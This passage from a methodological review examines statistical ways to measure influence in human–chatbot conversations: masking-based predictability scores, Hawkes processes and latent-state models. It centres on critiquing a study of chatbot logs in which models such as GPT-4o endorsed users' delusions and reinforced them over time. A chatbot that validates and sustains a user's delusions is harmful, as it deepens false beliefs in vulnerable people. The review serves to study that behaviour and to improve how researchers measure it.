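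These checks don't address who speaks first. Language models give much of their attention to the first token of a text, even if it means almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found this "attention sink" throughout standard language models, including small ones. Losing the first token can ruin a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which prediction error rose by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens left the usable context, and recovered when the researchers kept four of them. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained small models with a start marker always in first position. Removing the marker raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, an increase of about 7 bits per token.

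In the sample dialogue that Wang and colleagues print, the persuader speaks first. If that is typical, blocking the persuader's recent messages also blocks the first words of the conversation while they are within the lag window, which blocking the persuadee's messages never does. Losing those first words would make the persuadee's text much harder to predict for a reason unrelated to influence. Keeping a start marker unblocked would remove most of this problem, but Goodall and colleagues do not report whether the software did so.

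Several details fit this explanation without proving it:

- The persuader's score falls from the start of the conversation to the middle. The lag window was 16 turns and the conversations averaged about 36 scored units, so the opening would drop out of the window just before the middle. (Replies may also depend most on the persuader early on, when the charity is new to the other person.)
- In the synthetic conversations the window was 5 turns and the analysis skipped the first 5, so the opening was almost never in the window. Scores there were around 0.5 in both directions, and a speaker's position made no significant difference.
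- The low-quality counselling sessions averaged 37 utterances and the high-quality ones 80. If the therapist usually spoke first and the analysis included the early turns, the opening would affect about twice as large a share of the shorter sessions. Their scores were also about twice as high.

The supplement to Goodall and colleagues shows that masking text, which blocks the model's attention to it, can give a much higher estimate than deleting it. They applied a related measure to student essays to estimate how much a premise helps predict the claim it supports. For one premise, the estimate was 0.84 bits per token with deletion and 6.68 with masking. They attribute the difference to shifted token positions, and argue that it cannot occur in dialogue because both scores there use sequences of the same length. But the masked essay scores also compared sequences of the same length. A more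 likely cause is that masking text made the claim much harder to predict than deleting it did. The effect is probably smaller in dialogue, where the target's own earlier messages remain available, but the supplement doesn't include a test of this.

The reverse score of 0.05 may also be too low. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (2022) reports an average of about 20 messages per conversation in this corpus, so the 36 scored units are probably sentences. Persuaders often send several sentences in a row. When the model scores the third sentence of a reply, the persuadee's question is blocked but the persuader's first two sentences are not, and they already show what the question was about. The question therefore adds little to the model's prediction, even if the persuader was answering it.

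Merging consecutive sentences into one message removes the last of these problems. To test for the others, an analyst can leave the opening message unblocked, or replace the source's messages with ones of similar length from an unrelated conversation, and then recalculate the score. A high score for the unrelated messages would have to come from the mask, since those messages cannot have influenced the target.

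### Human and AI text on one scale

Chatbots pose a further difficulty because they tend to choose words to which language models assign high probability. The scoring model will therefore usually predict their text much better than human text. The score can't exceed the surprisal of the target's message when it is predicted without the source, so the maximum score is usually lower when the target is an AI.

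Suppose that blocking the chatbot's messages raises the surprisal of the user's text from 4.0 to 4.4 bits per token, and that blocking the user's messages raises the surprisal of the chatbot's text from 0.9 to 1.2. The AI-to-human score is then 0.4 and the human-to-AI score is 0.3, so the chatbot appears to have more influence. But as shares of the surprisal with the other party's messages blocked, the scores are 9% and 25%, so the user appears to have more. Neither scale is clearly right, because much of the surprisal in human text comes from typos, slang and free choices of wording that no earlier message could have predicted.

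Differences in message length also distort the per-token comparison. If a user's question determines the subject of a 400-token reply, it might contribute 40 bits, mostly in the opening sentences, because after that the reply's own words reveal the subject. This averages 0.1 bits per token. If the chatbot's reply contributes 10 bits to a 10-token answer from the user, the average is 1 bit per token. The chatbot seems to have ten times the user's influence, although it contributed a quarter as many bits.

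The bias can also go in the other direction. A scoring model related to the chatbot may capture how the chatbot responds to users much more accurately than how people respond to chatbots, which would inflate the human-to-AI score relative to the AI-to-human one. Goodall and colleagues used a Llama model to score text from GPT-5 nano partly to avoid this kind of circularity. They also advise using the same scoring model throughout a study, since different models' scores are not comparable. But a single scoring model can still predict one speaker much better than the other.

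Comparing scores in the same direction is safer. For example, an analyst could compare AI-to-human scores for two versions of a chatbot, because humans write the target text in both cases. The two groups of users should write messages of similar length and surprisal, and the two versions should send replies of similar length, since the mask blocks more text when replies are long.

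## Hawkes processes for the timing of messages

A Hawkes process models the timing of events, with each event temporarily raising the rate of later ones. An analyst can use it to estimate how much one speaker's messages raise the rate of the other's, and for how long. VARs and transfer entropy scores use the order of messages but ignore the time between them.

Alan Hawkes introduced the model in 1971. *Hawkes Processes* (Laub, Taimre and Pollett, 2015) surveys its uses, which include modeling earthquakes and aftershocks, gang killings and reprisals, and bursts of trading.

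### A rate that jumps and decays

The data are a list of times, each with a type. In a chatbot log, the events could be all of the user's and the AI's messages, or only those flagged for endorsing a delusion. The model gives each type an intensity, which is the expected number of events per hour at time $t$ given everything that happened before. For the user's events it is

$$\lambda_H(t) = \mu_H + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha_{HH}\, e^{-\beta_{HH}(t - t_i)} + \sum_{s_j < t} \alpha_{HA}\, e^{-\beta_{HA}(t - s_j)} ,$$

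where the $t_i$ are the times of the user's earlier events and the $s_j$ those of the AI's. The background rate $\mu_H$ covers events that no earlier event explains. Each AI event raises the user's rate by $\alpha_{HA}$ at once, and the rise then fades with a half-life of $0.69/\beta_{HA}$, in hours instead of turns. This fading curve is the kernel. The AI's intensity has the same form, so there are four kernels, one for each pathway.

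The area under a kernel, $n_{HA} = \alpha_{HA}/\beta_{HA}$, is the average number of user events that one AI event triggers directly. If an AI event raises the user's rate by 0.42 events per hour and the rise has a half-life of 30 minutes, then $\beta_{HA}$ is 1.39 and $n_{HA}$ is 0.3.

In a Hawkes process, each event is either spontaneous, coming from the background rate, or the offspring of one earlier event. The log doesn't record which, but the model gives each possible parent a probability equal to its share of the intensity at that time. Suppose a user's background rate is 0.10 per hour, and when he sends a flagged message, an earlier AI event is adding 0.21 per hour and one of his own earlier messages is adding 0.07. There is then a 55% chance that the AI event triggered the flagged message, an 18% chance that his own earlier message did, and a 26% chance that the flagged message was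 spontaneous.

### A worked example with flagged messages

Suppose the events are flagged messages, and an analyst has estimated the direct offspring for each pathway. They form a branching matrix:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} n_{HH} & n_{HA} \\ n_{AH} & n_{AA} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column lists the offspring of one type of event. On average, a flagged user message directly triggers 0.2 further flagged user messages and 0.4 flagged AI messages. A flagged AI message directly triggers an average of 0.3 flagged user messages and 0.1 further flagged AI messages.

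The offspring have offspring of their own. One flagged AI message leads, on average, to 0.3 user events and 0.1 AI events in the first generation. These lead to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.09 user events and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.13 AI events in the second, and the third generation contains 0.057 user events. Cascades die out if the spectral radius of $N$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The eigenvalues here are 0.5 and −0.2, so the radius is 0.5 and this condition is met.

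Adding up all generations, including the original event, gives a matrix inverse:

$$I + N + N^2 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.3 \\ -0.4 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.50 & 0.50 \\ 0.67 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right entry shows that one AI event eventually leads to 0.5 user events, 0.3 of them directly. The diagonal entries include the original event, and subtracting it leaves 0.33 further AI events for each AI event.

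Multiplying this matrix by the background rates gives the total rates. If 10 user events and 5 AI events arise spontaneously in 100 hours, the totals are 1.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 user events and 13.3 AI events. (A "spontaneous" AI event is still a reply, but no earlier flagged message triggered it.) Setting $n_{HA}$ to zero would lower the user's total to 10/0.8 = 12.5, so under the model, 5 of the 17.5 flagged user messages are due to the AI-to-human pathway.

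The model uses past events only to forecast the rate of later ones, so "triggered" does not imply causation here. Testing whether $n_{HA}$ is zero is a Granger test for event times, and hidden causes can mislead it as they can other Granger tests.

### Three applications to conversations between people

Guo and colleagues compared influence through turn-taking, which they modeled with a Hawkes process, with influence through word choice. In the Hawkes process, each utterance raised the other speakers' rates of speaking from the moment it ended. Using this model on the Supreme Court case *District of Columbia v. Heller*, they found far more influence from the justices to the attorneys than the reverse, as one would expect when justices ask questions and attorneys have to answer. The attorney who spoke first had the most influence through word choice, probably because he set the vocabulary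 for everyone else.

The contrast is clearer in *12 Angry Men*. Juror 8 casts the only initial "not guilty" vote, and the other eleven eventually agree with him. The turn-taking model gives him little influence because he spends much of the film answering other people's questions. Measured by word choice, he is one of only three jurors who influence others more than others influence them. A Hawkes model of message times therefore shows who gets answered, which can be nearly the opposite of who changes minds. Guo and colleagues also tried using one set of influence weights for both timing and words, but this predicted new data worse than separate weights did.

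The same caution applies to a much larger study of customer service. In *The Co-Production of Service*, Daw, Castellanos and colleagues (2020) fitted a two-speaker Hawkes model to 337,224 text conversations, containing nearly 5 million messages, from a communications company's contact centre. Each conversation began with a customer's query, and the model had no background rate, so it treated all later messages as triggered. The half-lives below are calculated from the fitted decay rates.

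| Pathway | Messages triggered directly | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Agent responds to customer | 0.889 | 10 minutes |
| Customer responds to agent | 0.381 | 65 seconds |
| Agent follows up own message | 0.422 | 52 seconds |
| Customer follows up own message | 0.239 | 11 minutes |

The agents' slow responses make sense because each was handling nearly five customers at once on average. The model reproduced the gaps between messages far better than a constant-rate model did. The largest difference between the simulated and actual cumulative distributions was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for the constant-rate model.

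Daw and colleagues conclude that the customer drives the conversation, because a customer's message prompts more activity from the agent than the reverse. But this could be because agents are paid to reply. The same pattern could appear in a contact centre where agents persuaded every customer to give up on a refund, so it doesn't show who has more influence over the outcome.

The matrix inverse also gives a quick check of the fit. For one initial query, these estimates imply 14.5 messages per conversation, close to the actual average of 14.7. They also imply that customers write 39% of the messages, but the reported share is 28%. The model seems to capture the number of messages better than each side's share of them.

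*The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (Ross and Deutsch, 2026) presents a model with two branching matrices, one for messages that open a conversation and one for replies, so that the two kinds of message can have different effects. If Ann asks a group chat who wants to go to a restaurant, Carl is likely to answer. If Ben asks and Ann writes "I would love to come!", Carl has less reason to reply to Ann. A standard Hawkes model gives both of Ann's messages the same influence on Carl.

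Ross and Deutsch fitted the new model to one year of a nine-person chat, using only who sent each message and when. A message from participant 3 triggered an average of 0.27 messages from participant 7 if it opened a conversation and 0.11 if it was a reply. The standard model's estimates tended to fall between the two values. In simulated data, the standard model also blurred this difference and set the background rate too high. When Ross and Deutsch simulated new chats from the fitted standard model, too many messages came within two hours of each other and the longest gaps were too long. Chats simulated from the new model matched the real chat better.

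The distinction could matter for delusions, because a chatbot that introduces a new false belief may have a different effect from one that repeats the user's. However, the model uses only timing to identify which messages open a conversation, so it would probably count a reply sent the next morning as an opening.

### How well the model suits chatbots

An ordinary chatbot replies once to every message, within seconds. A Hawkes process can't represent this rule, because the number of events each event triggers is random. If each user message triggered one reply on average, 37% of messages would get no reply and 26% would get two or more. The user usually waits for the reply before writing again, so sending a message makes another from the user less likely for a short time. A Hawkes model of all the messages would mostly give a poor description of the interface.

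Some chatbots do vary their timing. *Stephanie2*, for example, decides whether to send another message or wait. *Stephanie2* (2026) reports that people had more reply intervals longer than about 12 seconds with this chatbot than with an earlier version, and suggests that the waiting let them think and type at a more comfortable pace.

With ordinary chatbots, the times of flagged messages are more useful than the times of all messages. The chatbot always replies, but it doesn't always endorse a delusion, so the times of its endorsements carry some information. An analyst can also use a marked Hawkes process, in which the size of each jump in the rate depends on features of the event. In their richest model, Daw and colleagues let a message's sentiment and length change how much it raised each speaker's rate.

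The user's return after a gap is another suitable event, because the user chooses when it happens. If the man with the shop receipts closes the chat at midnight, he may open it again an hour later, at breakfast or next week. An analyst can estimate whether he returns sooner when the last reply endorsed his theory.

Proactive messages, which the AI sends without waiting for a prompt, make the AI's timing informative too. But the AI may choose a moment when people were about to write anyway. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tested language models on deciding when to post a given message in a group chat. The models posted it 11 turns too early on average, in conversations with a median length of 52 turns, and mostly justified their timing by the message's relevance. If an AI posts when its topic comes up, people's next messages on that topic will look like offspring of the AI's message.

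A proactive AI can also stay silent. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) studied the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Most comments never received a direct reply, and the replies usually arrived within seconds. Eziz therefore estimates the probability of a reply separately from its speed, and uses the half-life of a fitted kernel only as a secondary measure. This approach also suits proactive chatbots. Eziz warns that activating the agents on a schedule could produce similar patterns.

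### No calming influence, and no missing times

In the linear form of the model, events can only raise rates, because a negative jump could make the intensity negative. If a chatbot's sceptical questions make delusional messages rarer for an hour, the linear model can at best represent this with an AI-to-human entry of zero. The constraint also biases averages, because random error can push an estimate above zero but not below it. The average over many users will therefore be positive even if the chatbot has no effect on any of them.

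Nonlinear versions pass the sum of jumps through a function that is never negative. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Hawkes Processes with self-excitation or inhibition* (2021) provides a way to fit one. These versions are worth using for a question such as "does contradiction help?", even though events can no longer be divided into spontaneous and triggered ones and the matrix inverse no longer applies.

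The model also needs the time of every message, along with its text or labels. Released datasets often lack one or the other. Some of the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied have no timestamps. Ross and Deutsch published times and senders but no text, so nobody can flag the messages in their data. Guo and colleagues couldn't apply the turn-taking model to Federal Reserve meetings because the transcripts lacked the duration of each utterance.

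Rounded timestamps also cause problems. Laub and colleagues describe a study of share prices in which many events had the same one-second timestamp. The researchers separated these events by adding random fractions of a second, and a later analysis found that this biased the estimates. In a chat log with times rounded to the nearest minute, a whole exchange may share one timestamp. Random offsets could put a reply before the message it answers, so the analyst should at least preserve the recorded order. If the log has no times, a model in which influence decays with the number of turns instead of elapsed time is the better choice.

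### Daily rhythms that look like influence

Suppose a user chats only between ten and midnight and sends flagged messages at random, averaging three per hour, with none triggering another. His average rate over the whole day is 0.25 per hour, but just after a flagged message it is usually 3. A model with a constant background rate can fit this rise only through triggering. It will count the first flagged message of each night as spontaneous and most of the other five as offspring, giving a self-influence of about 0.8 when the true value is zero. If the chatbot's endorsements fall in the same two hours, the model will attribute some of this false influence to the AI.

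Financial researchers have seen the same error. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) fitted the model to 14 years of artificial data with a changing background and no triggering. The estimated number of offspring per event stayed near 1 for almost the whole period.

The remedy is to let the background rate vary over time. Ross and Deutsch gave each participant a base rate and multiplied it by factors for the hour, the day of the week and the month. They used the same factors for everyone, so the results could still be misleading if one member of the chat worked nights. For a single user who chats at irregular hours, the analyst can set the background rate to zero when no session is open, or make it proportional to how much the user is writing.

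It is hard to know how flexible the background rate should be. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) found that triggering in market data was still overestimated when the background changed too smoothly, and that the background had to vary over a few tens of minutes. But *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) shows that a model with a flexible background can mistake real bursts of triggering for changes in the background. A safer method is to fit two explanations of a burst, one in which triggering became stronger and one in which the background rose, and use the likelihood to choose between them. In simulations where only the background rose, this method wrongly reported runaway triggering less than 1% of the time.

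Sornette also shows that when triggering changes over time, a model that holds it constant can overestimate its average. In simulated records, each event had an average of 0.65 offspring, except during a short period when it had 1.35. Fitting a constant value typically gave 0.96, although the average over time was 0.79. A single very bad night in a user's record could therefore make their ordinary nights look close to runaway.

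Calendar variables can't account for a cause such as a night without sleep. Jung and Lee (2026), in *Common Signals, Spurious Cross-Excitation, and Identification in Multivariate Hawkes Processes*, prove that two series of events that never trigger each other, but respond to a hidden signal with different delays, can have exactly the same average rates and correlations over time as a Hawkes process with triggering. Statistics involving three events at a time can distinguish the two in principle, but they did so poorly in the paper's simulations when the signal was weak.

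### Fitting and checking the model

Analysts usually fit the model by maximum likelihood. If event $k$ happens at time $t_k$ and has type $d_k$ (user or AI), the log-likelihood of a record of length $T$ is

$$\log L = \sum_k \log \lambda_{d_k}(t_k) - \int_0^T \big(\lambda_H(u) + \lambda_A(u)\big)\,du .$$

The first term raises the log-likelihood when the rate is high at the moments when events happened, and the second lowers it when the rate is high the rest of the time. Daw and colleagues maximised the log-likelihood by alternately calculating the probability of each possible parent for every message and re-estimating the kernels from those probabilities.

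Laub and colleagues warn that estimates from small samples can be badly biased, depend heavily on the shape of the kernel, and be only locally optimal. Most users will have few flagged messages, so an analyst should start the optimization from several points, try a kernel with a slower decay, and pool users where possible. In *HawkesLLM*, Deng, Ye and Xie (2026) fitted a model to just 248 news articles and added a penalty that shrinks the jumps toward zero.

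To test whether the AI influences the human, the analyst fits the model with and without the AI-to-human kernel and compares the likelihoods. The usual thresholds don't strictly apply, because the jump can't be negative and its decay rate has no meaning if the jump is zero. The analyst can get a better threshold by simulating many records from the model without the kernel and fitting both versions to each.

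The standard check of the fit is the time-rescaling test. For each pair of consecutive user events, the analyst adds up the model's intensity over the gap between them:

$$r_k = \int_{t_{k-1}}^{t_k} \lambda_H(u)\,du .$$

If the rate was 0.2 per hour for four hours and then 1.2 per hour for ten minutes, the rescaled gap is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. When the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Too many short rescaled gaps mean the events cluster more than the model predicts.

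A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether the gaps follow that distribution, but not whether they are independent. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) reports this test and a test of independence, because a model can pass one and fail the other. It also calculates the gaps separately for normal and stressed periods. With chat logs, separate results for day and night would show whether the background rate has missed a daily rhythm.

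*Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) explains that p-values tend to be too high when the analyst tests the model on the data used to fit it, so a bad model passes too easily. They tend to be too low when the analyst tests the model on an independent sample.

Passing the residual test doesn't show that the triggering is real. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) also simulated events with an average of 0.5 offspring each and a background rate that switched between levels. A model with a constant background rate and at least one offspring per event passed the test on those data. An analyst should therefore report the AI-to-human estimate under several different backgrounds, and treat it as doubtful if it shrinks toward zero as the background becomes more flexible.

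## Latent-state models of accumulating influence

A transcript contains what a user wrote, but not how convinced he was. A latent-state model treats something like conviction as a hidden quantity that changes from turn to turn and affects each message, and it estimates that quantity from the messages. Mehta and colleagues call their model of delusional conversations a latent state model, but an analyst can calculate its states from the labels, so they are not hidden in this sense. This limits what their results can show about influence.

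### Hidden states and noisy messages

The standard form is the state-space model. Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series*, start with a simple version, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$x_t = \phi\,x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t .$$

In ecology, $x_t$ might be the true size of a fish population and $y_t$ the count from a survey. In a conversation, $x_t$ could be the user's conviction at message $t$ and $y_t$ the intensity score that a labeller gives the message, both measured relative to the user's usual level. The number $\phi$ is the share of conviction that carries over to the next message. The state noise $w_t$ covers everything else that changes the user's conviction, such as an alarming phone call, and its effect also carries over. The measurement noise $v_t$ covers odd word choices and labelling errors,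 which affect only that message's score.

The model assumes that the state depends on the past only through the previous state, and that the scores are independent of one another once we know the states. Any correlation between a user's messages must therefore come from the hidden state. This would be wrong for a user who repeats a phrase simply because he used it before.

An analyst can estimate the current state with a filter, which alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.8, the state noise has variance 1 and the measurement noise has variance 2. Before the user's next message, the estimate of his conviction is 4, with variance 2. The message then scores 7.

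- **Correct:** The weight on the new score is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway from 4 to 7, to 5.5. Its variance falls to 1.
- **Predict:** The estimate for the following message is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4, with a variance of 0.64 × 1 + 1 = 1.64.
- **Correct again:** If that message scores 3, the weight is 1.64 / (1.64 + 2) = 0.45, and the estimate falls to 4.4 − 0.45 × 1.4 = 3.8.

The Kalman filter estimates the latent state at each point in a conversation from the messages up to that point. A smoother also uses later messages, which makes its estimates more precise. But an analyst testing whether the AI's replies improve a forecast should use the filter, because a smoothed estimate already draws on the message to be forecast.

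The Kalman filter is exact only for linear equations with normally distributed noise, so yes/no labels need a different method. *Complementary roles of dorsal and ventral hippocampus in the flexible adaptation*, a study of mice choosing between the arms of a maze, uses a simple model for such data. The hidden state $x_t$ is how well the mouse has learned the task. It takes a random step up or down at each trial, and the probability of a correct choice is $1/(1+e^{-x_t})$. In chat logs, the same formula could give the probability that a message endorses a delusion.

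An analyst can fit such a model with a particle filter, which simulates many possible paths of the state, weights each by how well it predicted the actual labels, and regularly replaces low-weight paths with copies of better ones. For example, a path where the state is −2 gives a flagged message a probability of 12%, while a path where it is 0 gives 50%. If the message is flagged, the second path's weight rises about fourfold relative to the first's.

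The analyst usually has to estimate the parameters as well as the states. The parameters' likelihood is an average over all the paths the state could have taken, and calculating that average is the main difficulty in fitting these models.

### The model of delusional conversations

Mehta and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people, some through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others through media contacts. Ten used GPT-4o for most of their messages. The model covers 390,447 messages. The labeller flagged 15.3% of user messages (27,677) and 28.6% of chatbot messages (59,822) as endorsing a delusion.

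Each speaker has an equation with two states, one for each pathway that leads to that speaker. With the target of the influence first in each subscript, the equations are

$$\log\frac{\Pr(h_t=1)}{\Pr(h_t=0)} = \alpha_H + \beta_{HA}\,z_{HA,t} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH,t} ,$$
$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_t=1)}{\Pr(a_t=0)} = \alpha_A + \beta_{AH}\,z_{AH,t} + \beta_{AA}\,z_{AA,t} .$$

All four states follow the same rule, each with its own decay rate $\lambda$:

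$$z_t = e^{-\lambda}\,(z_{t-1} + u_t) .$$

For cross-influence, $u_t$ is the number of flagged messages that the other speaker has sent since the target's last message. For self-influence, $u_t$ is 1 if the target's last message was flagged and 0 otherwise. The index $t$ counts only the target's messages, and every state resets to zero at the start of each conversation.

For the AI-to-human pathway, the estimated $\lambda$ is 0.87, so $e^{-\lambda}$ is 0.419. Suppose the labels of a chatbot's first four replies are yes, yes, no, yes. The state at each of the user's next four messages is then:

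- 0.419 × (0 + 1) = 0.42
- 0.419 × (0.42 + 1) = 0.59
- 0.419 × (0.59 + 0) = 0.25
- 0.419 × (0.25 + 1) = 0.52

The second flagged reply takes the state higher than the first did because some of the first reply's influence remains. Mehta and colleagues call this accumulation. The model resembles a Hawkes process with time measured in turns instead of hours, except that influence adds to the log-odds and can therefore be negative.

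The intercepts $\alpha$ and slopes $\beta$ differ between people, and the model assumes that each follows a normal distribution. The decay rates are the same for everyone. To fit the model, the researchers used numerical integration to average the likelihood over each person's possible intercepts and slopes.

### What one flagged message adds

The estimates for the four pathways follow, with slopes in log-odds and half-lives in turns taken by the influenced speaker.

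| Pathway | Average slope $\beta$ | 95% interval | Standard deviation between people | Decay rate $\lambda$ | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to AI | 2.57 | −3.16 to 8.31 | 3.77 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| AI to human | 1.27 | 0.98 to 1.55 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| AI to self | 1.24 | 1.06 to 1.41 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 2.54 |
| Human to self | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 2.40 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that people have a strong but short-lived influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on people. The slopes of 2.57 and 1.27 overstate the strength of people's influence because the state decays once before it affects any message. A flagged message adds $\beta e^{-\lambda}$ to the log-odds of the target's next message, $\beta e^{-2\lambda}$ to the one after that, and so on. These additions sum to $\beta/(e^{\lambda}-1)$.

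| Pathway | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Total over all later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to AI | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| AI to human | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| AI to self | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 4.0 |
| Human to self | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

On the first turn, the two cross-influences are almost equal. The AI-to-human effect is larger from the second turn on, but it is "longer-lasting" only relative to the human-to-AI effect, since both have half-lives shorter than one turn. By the third turn, a flagged reply multiplies the odds that the user's message is delusional by only 1.10.

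For a user with the average intercept of −2.87, the probability of a delusional message is 5.4% when all the states are zero. One flagged reply from the chatbot raises it to 8.8% for the user's next message, 6.6% for the second and 5.9% for the third, ignoring any further effects through the messages in between. After a long run of flagged replies, it would be 12.4%. If all the user's messages had been flagged too, it would be 74%, and most of the increase in log-odds would come from those messages.

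The human-to-AI estimate is much less certain than the others. Mehta and colleagues write that the confidence intervals for all four pathways exclude zero, but the interval for this slope runs from −3.16 to 8.31. It is also suspiciously wide. Even if we knew each person's slope exactly, the average over 19 people would have a standard error equal to the standard deviation between people divided by $\sqrt{19}$. For AI-to-human influence, that is 0.63 / 4.36 = 0.14, which gives almost exactly the reported interval. The calculation matches the reported self-influence intervals equally well. For human-to-AI influence, it gives an interval from about 0.9 to 4.3, less than a third as wide as the reported one. Either the data hardly determine this slope or the numerical method misestimated its uncertainty.

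The spread between people is also odd. For the effect of people on chatbots, a normal distribution with a mean of 2.57 and a standard deviation of 3.77 implies that for a quarter of users, endorsing a delusion makes the chatbot less likely to endorse one. This is hard to believe because chatbots tend to agree with their users. For the effect of chatbots on people, the fitted distribution implies a negative slope for only about 2% of people. Mehta and colleagues were surprised that the effect of people on chatbots varied more than the reverse effect, and they advise caution because the estimates of spread depend mainly on 19 participants.

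### Why AI self-influence dominates

Slopes and decay rates describe the effect of one flagged message. To measure how much each pathway contributed in the conversations, Mehta and colleagues multiplied each person's slope by the state at every message and averaged the results. AI self-influence had by far the highest average, at 1.08 in log-odds, and its contribution exceeded 2 in about a quarter of messages. They conclude that people can set off a delusion in the moment but the chatbot acts as a "flywheel" that keeps it going.

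These averages depend on how often each speaker's messages are flagged as well as on how much each flagged message adds. We can approximate them by multiplying the totals in the previous table by the number of flagged messages from the source for every message by the target:

| Pathway | Total per flagged message | Flagged source messages per target message | Product | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
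| AI to self | 4.0 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Human to self | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| AI to human | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Human to AI | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The approximation ignores differences between people and influence cut off when a conversation ends. It still comes close for the first three pathways, and it shows where the ranking comes from. A flagged chatbot message adds only a third more to the chatbot's later messages than a flagged user message adds to the user's. The chatbot's product is 2.5 times the user's mainly because its messages are flagged almost twice as often. If both speakers' messages were flagged 15.3% of the time, the products would be 0.61 for the chatbot and 0.46 for the user.

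Frequency also explains why users' self-influence and the AI's influence on them have nearly the same average, even though self-influence is more than three times as strong per flagged message. Chatbot messages may be flagged more often partly because they are longer, so a change in how the labeller treats length could change the ranking of the pathways even if the conversations stayed the same.

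For human-to-AI influence, the reported average is two and a half times the product. This influence exceeded 1 in 11.8% of messages, although a user with the average slope could not exceed 0.76 even by endorsing the delusion in every message. The users who sent most of the flagged messages may have had much higher slopes than average, or 2.57 may be too low. Either way, the average slope is a poor guide to these logs.

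Mehta and colleagues also calculated how long each pathway's influence stayed elevated, using the autocorrelation of the product of the slope and the state. This autocorrelation remained statistically significant for 17 messages for AI self-influence, 9 for human self-influence, 8 for AI-to-human influence and 5 for human-to-AI influence.

These figures do not measure how long one message's influence lasts, since after eight turns the AI-to-human state retains only $e^{-0.87 \times 8}$, or about 0.1%, of the original effect. The autocorrelation would be just as small if flagged replies occurred at random, but it lasts longer because they cluster together. This clustering could arise because the speakers keep each other going or because only some conversations are about the delusion. The number of significant lags also depends on the amount of data, since more conversations would make smaller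 correlations significant.

Safety tests usually present a chatbot with a simulated delusional user and score its response. Because Mehta and colleagues estimate that AI self-influence is strong, they propose also testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has sent a harmful message. That test would be worth running even if their model overestimates self-influence, because it measures the chatbot's behavior directly.

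### What the likelihood-ratio test compares

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the AI-to-human pathway, so that users' messages depended only on their own earlier messages, while chatbots still responded to both speakers. The log-likelihood was −128,601.92 with the pathway and −130,105.75 without it. Twice the difference is 3,007.66. The usual threshold for removing three parameters (here the average slope, its spread and the decay rate) is 7.81.

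The test depends entirely on how well the model predicts the users' messages, because the researchers fitted the two speakers' equations separately and removing the pathway changes only the user's equation. The log-likelihood gain averages 0.0083 per message, or 0.012 bits, over 180,921 user messages. This is close to the 0.014 bits in the earlier example where an endorsing reply doubled a user's risk of a delusional message, so a real effect of this size could matter. But the test statistic is in the thousands mainly because there are so many messages.

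The threshold of 7.81 is only approximate, for much the same reasons as in a test of a Hawkes kernel. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, review the situations in which the usual chi-square distribution fails, and two of them apply here:

- **A parameter on its boundary.** Without the pathway, the spread of the slopes is zero, and a spread can't be negative. If we knew the decay rate, the correct reference distribution would be an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, and the threshold would fall to about 5.1.
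- **A parameter with no meaning under the null hypothesis.** If the AI has no influence, the fitting procedure can choose whichever decay rate suits the random patterns in the data best, which raises the threshold again.

*Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues, 2026) derives the correct large-sample distribution when both problems occur together. This is the distribution of the mixture's largest value over all possible values of the meaningless parameter. The theory also covers cases where, at some of those values, the data contain no information about the tested parameter. Something similar happens here when the decay rate is very high, because the state is then almost zero and the slope has no effect.

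An analyst can get a better threshold by simulation, as with Hawkes processes. No plausible correction would bring the threshold near 3,008, so the AI-to-human term clearly improves the fit to these labels. It would still be useful to know how much each of the 19 people contributes to the improvement, because a few heavy users could account for most of it.

The more serious limitation is that neither version allows the user's mood or the topic to change during a conversation for reasons the labels don't record. Such a change is a confounder if it affects both speakers, and it could produce the better fit even if the chatbot has no influence.

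Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders or a misspecified model could distort their estimates. Their abstract still presents the results as the first quantitative evidence that conversations between people and chatbots can form feedback loops of delusion. On their project page, they use the more careful phrase "consistent with feedback loops", which is better supported.

### Computed states and hidden states

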